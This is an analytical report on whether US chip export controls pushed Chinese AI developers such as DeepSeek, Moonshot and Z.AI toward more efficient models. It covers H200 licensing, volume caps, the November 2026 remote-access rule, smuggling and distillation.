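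The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, a weaker source, reports that the American licences required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Chinese regulators told the same companies to use them only outside the country. Hong Kong may have been the only place that satisfied both governments, since American export rules treat it as part of China and Beijing runs it as a separate customs territory.

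In early November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, put the stock waiting in Hong Kong at about 600,000 H200s. Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. It also cites a July report in the technology publication *The Information* that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and to run models on Chinese chips where possible.

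Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

### Whether the cap ever bound

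The $2.4 billion and the 600,000 chips are hard to reconcile, because together they imply a price of $4,000 a chip. An eight-chip H200 server sold in mainland China for about 2 million yuan in the autumn of 2025, or roughly $38,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion buys a little over 60,000 chips, though the true number is probably higher because the server price includes other parts and a black-market markup. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips in Hong Kong as sales, or the sources overestimated the stock.

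The cap does not seem to have limited sales on either figure. Sales of 60,000 to 100,000 chips would be around a tenth of the estimated allowance for the H200, and a stock of 600,000 in Hong Kong would be about 70 percent of it. If Blockport is right that each licence covered up to 75,000 chips, ten buyers could have taken 750,000, which is also below the cap. The 50 percent limit could explain Nvidia's halt only if CNAS's estimate of American sales were far too high.

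Beijing's limit was the one that actually restricted imports. By the end of October 2026, the price of an H200 server in mainland China had risen to more than 6 million yuan, three times its level a year earlier. Not all of the increase is licence rent, because the high-bandwidth memory that the H200 needs was sold out and demand for AI chips was rising everywhere. The price also comes from one unnamed source. Still, buyers would be unlikely to pay three times as much in an unofficial market if approved imports were available in volume.

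Beijing's limit was an import quota meant to help domestic producers, like the American quotas on cars and steel. Officials reserved the scarce H200s for training, the work for which Chinese chips are least suitable. This resembles the gain that Khandelwal and colleagues attribute to better allocation of clothing licences, though nobody has measured whether the chips went to the companies that could use them best.

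The limit did not raise the average quality of imports. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of more than $35 billion, or about $12,000 each. Beijing limited the H200 while weaker cards remained outside Washington's cap, so buyers compensated by ordering more of the weaker cards. Some of the orders may not be delivered.

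The H200 episode therefore provides no evidence on whether an American volume cap leads to better algorithms or better Chinese chips, because Chinese firms would have received about the same number of H200s without the 50 percent limit. They worked on both in 2026, but in response to the performance thresholds, Beijing's import policy and doubts about future supply. Beijing's policy may be a response to the controls, since Washington's repeated changes to them had given it good reason not to depend on American chips.

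Even if the cap had been tight, it would have missed some of the supply, because it counts exports to China but not smuggled chips or chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

### Proposals to cap China's share

In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary and suggested letting American companies sell China chips slightly better than the best ones it makes in quantity. He also suggested that the United States hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's. *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* (House Select Committee on China, 2025) summarises the letter.

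Moolenaar's *SCALE Act* (2026), a House of Representatives bill from April, would put this into law with tighter numbers. Exported chips could have at most 110 percent of the performance of the best Chinese chip made in China in large enough volume to meet a quarter of the country's yearly demand. If no Chinese chip met that test, exports would stop. The bill keeps the 50 percent condition and adds a presumption of denial for any sale that would take China and other listed countries above 5 percent of the US total for computing hardware. It applies that limit separately to processing power, memory and links between chips, so swapping H200s for memory-rich H20s would not get around it.

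The 5 percent limit would probably have blocked every licence from the first day, because sales could begin only once the United States had more than 20 times as much AI computing power as China. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that it has 9 to 12 times as much, which puts China at 8 to 11 percent of the American total. The bill also counts chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries, which would raise China's share further.

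The 110 percent rule would exclude the H200 even without that limit. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the H200 has about 32 percent more processing power and 50 percent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, which they treat as China's best chip. The H20 is far slower than the 910C but has about 25 percent more memory bandwidth, so a chip with the H20's memory would also fail if the 110 percent rule applied to each measure.

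Under a peg of this kind, a Chinese company that builds a better chip raises the threshold, and Nvidia may then sell something slightly better to the same customers. A fixed threshold would shield the company from that competition. The bill's stated aims include "crowding out their domestic markets with United States AI hardware". Whether this would discourage Huawei depends on Beijing, which could refuse the imports, as it largely did with the H200. Under the share limit, each chip made in a Chinese factory reduces the number of American chips allowed in by one, until domestic production fills the whole allowance and the limit has no further effect.

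Phillips-Robins and Tan prefer a looser version. They would allow chips that match the best widely available Chinese ones and aim for an American lead of 8 or 9 to 1. If the lead started at 10 to 1, a move to 8 to 1 would let China's stock grow by a quarter relative to the American one. They acknowledge that the starting ratio is not well known. For 2025, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. If officials updated the ratio once a year, an error of that size would lead to a year of wrong decisions, and the exported chips would stay in use for several years after that.

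Congress is closer to passing a simple ban on the newest chips. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. For at least 18 months, the act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The ban is based on a performance threshold, and H200 sales would still be allowed under their 50 percent cap.

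## DeepSeek's efficient models

DeepSeek's models offer better evidence than the H200 episode on whether scarcity makes AI developers more efficient. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, publishes detailed accounts of how it builds its models. In December 2024 it released V3, a language model that it rated about equal to leading American ones and said cost $5.6 million to train. It trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, the chip with slowed links that Nvidia sold in China under the 2022 rule. Many commentators concluded that export controls had forced DeepSeek to become efficient.

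### Less memory and fewer calculations

As a language model writes, it repeatedly refers to the earlier text. To avoid repeating calculations, the chip stores numbers for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word). According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), each layer of V3 divides its attention among 128 "heads". Without compression, each layer would store 32,768 numbers per token. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention (MLA), trains the model to compress these into 576 numbers and expand them again when needed.

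V3 stores 70 kilobytes per token across its 61 layers, at two bytes a number. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper by DeepSeek engineers, gives 516 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which already uses a simpler way of saving memory. A 100,000-token conversation therefore takes up 7 gigabytes with V3 and 52 with Llama, and an H800 has 80 gigabytes of memory.

V3 also does fewer calculations because most of its layers use a design called mixture of experts. Each of these layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert processes every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any given token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 takes about 250 billion calculations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters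 for every token.

Finally, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In principle this doubles a chip's speed and halves the memory the numbers need, but rounding errors can ruin a long training run. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups so that one extreme value would distort only its own group. It also moved running totals to a more precise part of the chip, because the H800's fast units kept only about 14 bits of each total. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

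### Working around slow links

A mixture-of-experts model has to move a lot of data between chips, because the experts a token needs sit on different ones. In V3's training, moving data would have taken about as long as calculating. Each server held eight chips. The links inside a server carried 160 gigabytes a second per chip, while the network between servers carried 50.

DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to at most four servers. The token crossed the slow network once for each server, and the faster internal links then passed it to the right chips. The engineers also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage traffic, so 15 percent of the units did no arithmetic for the model. They wrote some of the traffic code in the chip's low-level instructions, and they scheduled the work so that one batch of data moved while the chip calculated another.

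The bottleneck for DeepSeek-V3 was the network between servers, not the H800's slowed links between chips, and clusters of unrestricted H100s commonly use network cards of the same speed. By DeepSeek's calculation, the slowed links could have served up to 13 experts per token without taking extra time, and V3 uses eight. People usually cite V3's design as a response to the export controls, and Zhao and colleagues do describe choices that fit the H800's reduced link speed. DeepSeek may have chosen a design that left the links this much room. For example, it avoided splitting individual calculations across chips, a common technique that depends heavily on fast links.

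### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, using 2,048 H800 chips. The main training took 2.664 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about 54 days on that cluster. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour to get an estimated cost of $5.576 million.

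The figure is the hypothetical cost of renting the chips for one successful run. DeepSeek states that it leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of building R1, the reasoning model whose outputs DeepSeek used in the final tuning. Buying the 2,048 chips would have cost far more than renting them for two months, about $72 million at the $280,000 that Tom's Hardware reported for an eight-chip H800 server.

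V3's training compute was also less surprising than the headlines suggested. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to a model of V3's design and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours, within about 12 percent of what DeepSeek reported. V3 needed relatively little compute because it uses only a small share of its parameters on each token. The formulas don't measure the quality of the resulting model, so they cannot show whether DeepSeek got unusual quality for the compute it used.

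### Sparse attention and the V4 models

In ordinary attention, a model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. DeepSeek's V3.2, from December 2025, introduced sparse attention. A scoring step that takes little compute picks a fixed number of earlier tokens, and the model does the full calculation only on those.

V4, which DeepSeek previewed in April 2026, also compresses the text first. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some layers merge every 4 tokens into one entry and then select up to 1,024 entries. Other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the resulting entries. The latest 128 tokens stay uncompressed because they usually matter most. With a million tokens, a selective layer in the larger model, V4-Pro, picks 1,024 of 250,000 entries, and a heavily compressed layer uses about 7,800.

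The table compares V3 with the two V4 models. Its training computation figures are estimates based on a common rule of thumb of six calculations per active parameter per token.

| | V3 | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 671 billion | 284 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Active per token | 37 billion | 13 billion | 49 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 32 trillion | 33 trillion |
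| Training computation, estimated | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Calculations per token written, against V3.2 | – | 10% | 27% |
| Memory for earlier text, against V3.2 | – | 7% | 10% |

The savings in the last two rows apply to texts of a million tokens. On short texts, V4-Pro probably does more calculation than V3.2 because it has a third more active parameters. V4-Flash is clearer evidence of better algorithms and data. Before final tuning, it beat V3.2 on 17 of DeepSeek's 24 tests, with roughly three-quarters of V3's training computation. V4-Pro, however, took about three times as much computation to train as V3.

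DeepSeek also reduced the time chips spend waiting for data. It split the model's experts into small waves, so that a chip calculates one wave while the data for the next arrives. This made the model run 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong versions without the overlap. DeepSeek calculates that one gigabyte per second of link speed is enough to keep data transfer from slowing down 6.1 trillion calculations per second, and that faster links add little beyond that.

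### DeepSeek on Huawei chips

DeepSeek tested the wave scheme on Huawei's Ascend chips as well as Nvidia's. *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't name the chips used for the main training, so it doesn't support claims that they were Huawei's. It also doesn't give GPU-hours or a cost to compare with V3's.

Most of the evidence on Huawei's chips concerns running finished models. Fortune (2026) reported at V4's launch that DeepSeek expected to cut V4-Pro's price once Huawei made more of its Ascend 950 chips. By late September DeepSeek had released Ascend versions of its main software libraries (Shan and Patel, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026). In December it published the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on Ascend for its customers (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

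Chinese chips are further behind in training models than in running them. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, reports the Shenzhen government's statement that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips handled the tuning stage that follows the main training. The equivalent stage for V3 took 0.2 percent of the GPU-hours. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, writes that Chinese chipmakers still struggle with training, which is far more complex than running models.

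DeepSeek's V5 may be the harder test. *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) describes a plan to make Huawei's chips the core hardware for the whole training run. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the report comes from the Chinese financial newspaper *STAR Market Daily*, which cited industry sources.

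### The US government's evaluations

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, has evaluated DeepSeek's models more than once. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that they lagged behind American models in performance, security and adoption, and also on cost, despite V3's reputation for being cheap.

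The results for V4-Pro were better, especially on cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, places the model about eight months behind the American frontier and calls it the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4-Pro scored 97 percent on one competition mathematics test, against 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private CAISI software test, V4-Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78, and on a set of hard cybersecurity problems they scored 32 and 71 percent. Developers can tune a model toward well-known public tests, so the private ones deserve more weight. CAISI is an agency of a rival government, but it committed to its list of tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

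CAISI compared V4-Pro's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found with similar ability and price. V4-Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and the results ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. These figures use the developers' list prices, which reflect profit margins or subsidies, so they measure efficiency only loosely. DeepSeek's price for text that its system has already processed and stored is consistent with its engineering. It charges $0.0145 per million tokens, about a fifth of OpenAI's price, and V4's compression makes such text much smaller to store.

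### Did scarcity cause the savings?

One way to look for the effect of the controls is to check whether each technique reduces the need for what the rule restricted, which until October 2023 was link speed. If a technique would have been just as useful on an unrestricted H100, its existence is weak evidence that the rule caused it.

| Technique | What it saves | Did the 2022 rule restrict that? | Would it pay on an H100? |
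|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed attention memory | Memory space and bandwidth | No | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Calculations | No, and it adds traffic | Yes |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Calculations, memory, some traffic | Only the traffic | Yes |
| At most four servers per token | Traffic between servers | No | Yes |
| Reserved processing units | Time lost to traffic | Partly | Yes, perhaps with fewer units |
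| Sparse attention | Calculations and memory for long texts | No | Yes |

Only the traffic engineering addresses link speed, and it would help on an H100 too. The choice of mixture of experts suggests that slow links were not DeepSeek's main worry, since a developer with that worry would hesitate to use a design that needs so much communication. The idea also predates the controls, as Google researchers published versions of it in 2017 and 2020.

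The test can detect a fix for a particular defect, like the gins that British inventors built for Indian cotton, but it misses responses to a general shortage. A developer that cannot get enough computing power has more reason to pursue every saving, including those that would help any developer. After October 2023 the rule restricted calculation speed itself, so sparse attention could be a response to it. It could equally be a response to demand for models that handle very long documents and tasks. DeepSeek gives this reason, and developers everywhere face the same demand.

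Still, there is a reasonable case that the shortage mattered. Engineers seldom program a chip's traffic by hand when they can buy faster links. Zhao and colleagues say they designed V3 around the limits of its hardware. Shan and Patel wrote in October 2026 that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". The Ascend software is probably the clearest response to the controls, because a company with mature code for Nvidia chips and a free choice of hardware would have little reason to rewrite it. Shan and Patel point out that pressure to build an all-Chinese supply chain also played a part. The Ascend software shifts DeepSeek toward Chinese chips, but it doesn't by itself reduce the computation a model needs.

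DeepSeek's engineers chose slow links between chips to save money, and started working around them, while faster ones were still legally on sale. This is evidence against the idea that the caps pushed them toward efficiency. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s built in 2021, the year before the first rule. The team bought a cheaper version of the A100 and at first did without the direct links between chips that Nvidia's standard servers include. The chips reached about 83 percent of the standard version's speed on basic arithmetic, and the cluster cost about half as much. To make up for the weaker links, the team wrote software that overlapped calculation with data transfer. The cluster also gave DeepSeek a large stock of research chips that the rules never affected.

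V3's cost also seems close to what the industry was achieving anyway. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was roughly on that trend. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports export controls, so his estimate isn't neutral. But if it is even roughly right, V3 had little extra efficiency that could be attributed to the controls.

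The controls probably shaped how DeepSeek handled data traffic between chips and pushed it toward Huawei. There is only weak evidence that they caused its larger savings, which were in memory and computation. That evidence would be stronger if DeepSeek had cut computation faster than developers who could buy any chip they wanted, but V3 doesn't show that it did.

DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. His statement confirms that the shortage was real, as it must have been if it induced DeepSeek to become more efficient. It also suggests that Liang thought the shortage held the company back, and the 8-bit trials show why. In one trial, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of its V2 on about a trillion tokens. At V3's pace, that run would take about 110,000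 GPU-hours, and the 16-bit run for comparison would take at least as many. Together, the two runs would take about 8 percent of the GPU-hours used for V3's entire training, to check a single technique. With fewer chips, DeepSeek would have had to delay a model or skip the check.

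## Moonshot, Z.AI and the restrictions of November 2026

It is unclear how much of DeepSeek's efficiency the chip controls caused. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, complicates the question further because it may have obtained restricted chips despite the controls. In July 2026 it released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot attributes K3's performance to a more efficient design, while the White House attributes it to restricted Nvidia chips and copying from an American model.

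### How K3 saves computation

Moonshot reports in the launch post on its Kimi product site that K3 has about 2.5 times the "scaling efficiency" of K2, its July 2025 model. K3's methods should therefore reach a given quality with about 40 percent of the computation K2's needed. Moonshot credits the gain to three design changes, along with better training methods and data.

Kimi Delta Attention reduces the work on long texts. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, three-quarters of K3's attention layers keep a running summary of fixed size instead of looking back at every earlier token, so the work per token stays the same however long the text grows. A summary loses detail, so one layer in four still looks back over the whole text, using the compressed memory that DeepSeek introduced. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* lists 69 summary layers and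 24 full ones. In K3.1 Pro, released in November, Moonshot replaced the 24 full layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which selects at most 2,048 earlier positions.

Attention Residuals change how layers pass on their results. Normally each layer receives the sum of all earlier layers' results, and by K3's 93rd layer the early results make up very little of that sum. K3 instead learns how much weight to give each earlier block of layers. According to Raschka, this adds about 4 percent overhead in training and 2 percent in running the model, and produces a small but consistent gain in quality.

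K3 is also a sparser mixture of experts than V3. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, while V3 uses 8 of 256, and it compresses each token's data before the experts process it. With so many experts, some tend to be idle while others are overloaded, which wastes chips. Moonshot's engineers wrote a router that evens out the load in one calculation, whereas DeepSeek's router adjusted it in small steps.

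K3 still needs a great deal of computation. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), gives 104 billion active parameters per token. At the usual six calculations per active parameter, each token of training text takes about 625 billion calculations, twice as many as for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and nearly three times as many as for V3. The gain did not end Moonshot's shortage either. Shen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company paused new subscriptions within days of the launch because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Later that month, Chen (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* that Moonshot was planning a much larger successor and seeking more of Nvidia's restricted chips.

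The 2.5-fold gain doesn't clearly show an effect of the controls. Moonshot took a year to go from K2 to K3. By Dario Amodei's yardstick of a fourfold fall in cost each year, that progress was ordinary, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. Raschka also notes that K3's compressed experts are essentially those in Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model from Nvidia, which is not short of chips.

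### The White House's explanation

Within a week of the launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking American export controls. As Stan (2026) reported in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, Kratsios wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, meaning it had trained K3 on Fable's answers.

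Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's performance came from original improvements to its architecture, not from distillation, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese article based largely on Reuters. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it, though he had an obvious commercial interest.

In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report on documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 such servers. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, 32 servers would hold 256 chips. Their combined rated speed would equal that of more than 800 H100s, or about two-fifths of the cluster that trained V3.

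Using chips in Thailand may not have been illegal. In early November, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described renting abroad as a loophole, because American law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers. The US government has since asserted that some earlier arrangements like this already broke the rules, but lawyers at Morrison Foerster call that reading contestable in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

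Both explanations could be true. Restricted chips would explain how Moonshot could train such a large model, but they would not improve what it got from each calculation. Distillation could improve that, because a stronger model's answers are very good training data and Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure includes the effect of better data. Anyone can confirm the design changes in the published model, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from them and how much from the data.

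### Renting, smuggling and copying

Renting chips abroad is the simplest way round an export limit, since the chips never enter China. Nobody has published a reliable total for how much computing power Chinese firms obtained this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave no figure when it moved against the practice in November, as EconoTimes noted in *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). For Moonshot, at least, the amount was large. The Information, in *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*, describes a contract for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. At the late-October market rate of $7.72 an hour for a B300, $150 million would rent about 2,200 of them for a year.

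Estimates of smuggling are better but still rough. CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 restricted chips into China in 2024. EconoTimes, in *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), reports a researcher's estimate that about a third of the AI computing power inside China came in by evading the controls, with Chinese-made chips accounting for another third and legally imported chips the rest. Malaysia's server exports to China also rose by several billion dollars after the United States barred direct sales. The researcher thinks smuggling peaked between late 2024 and mid-2025, but could not tell whether it then fell or the smugglers got better at hiding it.

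Distillation replaces some of the work of training rather than supplying chips. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it suspected were part of distillation campaigns. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic tied more than 23 million of them to Moonshot, and that OpenAI accused users linked to the company of trying to extract its models' reasoning. If each exchange yielded 2,000 tokens, 23 million would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. Copying on that scale can't replace the main training run, but it is much more useful in later tuning, where a developer needs good worked answers and would otherwise have to pay experts or use computing power to produce them.

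*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers thought in October that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones, and that the gap could grow to nine months if distillation stopped entirely. By that informed guess, Chinese models would be another three to six months behind without distillation.

Economists expect evasion to increase with the licence rent, because the evader collects the rent. Suppose a chip sells for $35,000 outside China, and smuggling one in costs $15,000 in transport, middlemen and seized shipments. If Chinese buyers will pay only $45,000, smuggling loses money. If a tighter cap raises the price to $60,000, each smuggled chip earns $10,000, and smugglers will bring in more until the price falls towards $50,000. The cost of evasion therefore limits how far a cap can raise the price, and so limits the reward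 for designing algorithms that need fewer chips. Chinese developers who could rent chips freely in Malaysia or Thailand were under much less pressure to economise than one would expect from the export rules alone.

Better enforcement raises that limit. H200 server prices inside China had risen by October 2026, which is at least consistent with evasion having become harder.

### The rule on remote access

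The new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop customers from getting round existing restrictions by renting from data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries with more than 12 million TPP in total. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

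The threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, works like a volume cap on renting. DeepSeek's main training run for V3 took 54 days on 2,048 H800s, which calculate at the same speed as H100s. The same run would take almost five months on a cluster at the limit, and V4-Pro, which needed about three times as much computation, would take well over a year. If the Indonesian contract had run for a year, it would have given Moonshot about ten times the limit.

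A company could rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators. That would work for running finished models and for small experiments, but not for training a large model, which requires the chips to exchange results constantly. Like any cap set in TPP, this one also gives customers near the limit a reason to rent chips with faster memory.

陳 cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Moonshot dropped the Indonesian contract in the week of the announcement. The Business Times, alongside *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), reported that the hourly price of a B300 had since fallen 7 percent to $7.19, and that Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. If the rule caused that fall, it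 made chips cheaper outside China while they were getting more expensive inside, which widens the price gap that smugglers profit from.

Meanwhile, American developers were making their models harder to copy. Cornelißen writes that since September OpenAI and Anthropic have answered suspicious requests badly or passed them to weaker models, and that Chinese researchers suspect the answers carry hidden watermarks. According to Constantin, Moonshot responded by distilling Google's and Meta's models instead.

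### Delays, and a smaller model

By late November four Chinese companies had reported or forecast slower progress.

| Company | Effect | Cause given | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Defences against distillation, in part | Two unnamed people, one of whom gave the cause, through Reuters |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 may slip to early 2027 or later | The November rule | Unnamed person, through Reuters |
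| Moonshot | Six months between major models could become a year or more | Complete loss of overseas computing, if it happens | Unnamed people, through Reuters |
| Tencent | Next model late, development slower | Chip controls, according to an analyst | Company statement |
| Alibaba | Slower cloud growth until 2028 | Chip controls, according to an analyst | Company statement |

Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) designed GLM-5.5 with about 3 trillion parameters. To fill the gap, it released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 on 23 November. Z.AI says the smaller model matches models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) points out that the company published no test scores for GLM-5.4 itself to support this.

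The design loops each token through a block of 28 layers twice, so the model does more calculation without storing more parameters. Le Fil IA's *Z AI lance GLM-5.4* (2026), an article written by software, gives results from Z.AI's trial on a 30-billion-parameter model. With about 10 percent more training computation, the model's score rose from 19 to 30 percent on a competition mathematics test and from 48 to 56 percent on a set of hard science questions. Those are large gains, but looping may do less for a model 25 times the size that already scores much higher.

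GLM-5.4 does look like a response to a shortage. Z.AI took the base model it already had and trained it further, which costs far less than starting again, much as British mills fitted new parts to old carding machines before they bought new ones. But the loop saves memory and uses more calculation per token, and calculation is what the November rule counts. Companies short of chips aren't the only ones to use loops. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, notes that the American company Thinking Machines Lab had released a looped model three days earlier.

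Moonshot is more exposed than Z.AI because it trains on chips rented abroad, while Z.AI has begun to use its own data centre, which has Chinese chips. Moonshot released K2, K2.5 and K3 about six months apart. If it lost all overseas access, K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent more chips in Europe, where the 12 million TPP limit also applies, and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Alibaba says it will train its next model on chips made in China.

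### Reading the first weeks

The rule cannot have caused GLM-5.5 to miss its planned November release, because the rule took effect only on the 19th and existing data centres can keep serving Chinese customers until February. Two people told Reuters that the model was late, and one of them partly blamed the defences against distillation. GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of its predecessor, so it might have been late even without any restrictions.

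The articles by Constantin, 陳 and Cornelißen and the one in The Business Times all rely on the same Reuters report for the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot, so they count as one piece of evidence. Insiders also have reasons to blame Washington for a late model. Their remarks about distillation are more credible because they are embarrassing. Moonshot maintained in July that copying had contributed nothing, but if that were true, blocking it would not have slowed the company down.

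Tencent and Alibaba spoke on the record, but EconoTimes's source for the link to the chip controls is Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research. Sun expects developers such as Z.AI and Moonshot to suffer most. She thinks DeepSeek is better placed because it built its methods around efficiency and has used Huawei chips.

These reports are good evidence that Chinese developers had been relying on foreign computing power and American models, and that some of what looked like efficiency under the cap was evasion. They provide almost no evidence about whether scarcity produces better algorithms. During the cotton shortage, British patents for gins peaked two to three years after the blockade began. New methods for training AI also take months to test, and the tests need the same chips that the rule has made harder to rent. Two restrictions also tightened at about the same time, so even a clear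 slowdown in 2027 would be hard to attribute to either one.

K4 will be a better test. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips and still releases K4 before the middle of 2027, the insiders' forecast was too pessimistic. But scarcity could be credited only if Moonshot's efficiency gain exceeded both the previous year's 2.5-fold improvement and American developers' gain over the same months.

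## Huawei's chips, packaging and clusters

Chinese developers that can no longer rent Nvidia's chips abroad are turning to Chinese chips. The largest Chinese supplier is Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment, which designs a family of AI chips called Ascend. American restrictions hit Huawei before they hit China's AI developers. In 2019 the United States put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Huawei then lost access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

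### Two dies in one package

Chipmakers normally speed up a chip by moving to a finer manufacturing process, which fits more circuits on each die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer). SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has been stuck at the "7-nanometre" generation, which Nvidia last used for its 2020 A100 chip. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, McGuire blames American and allied controls on chipmaking tools.

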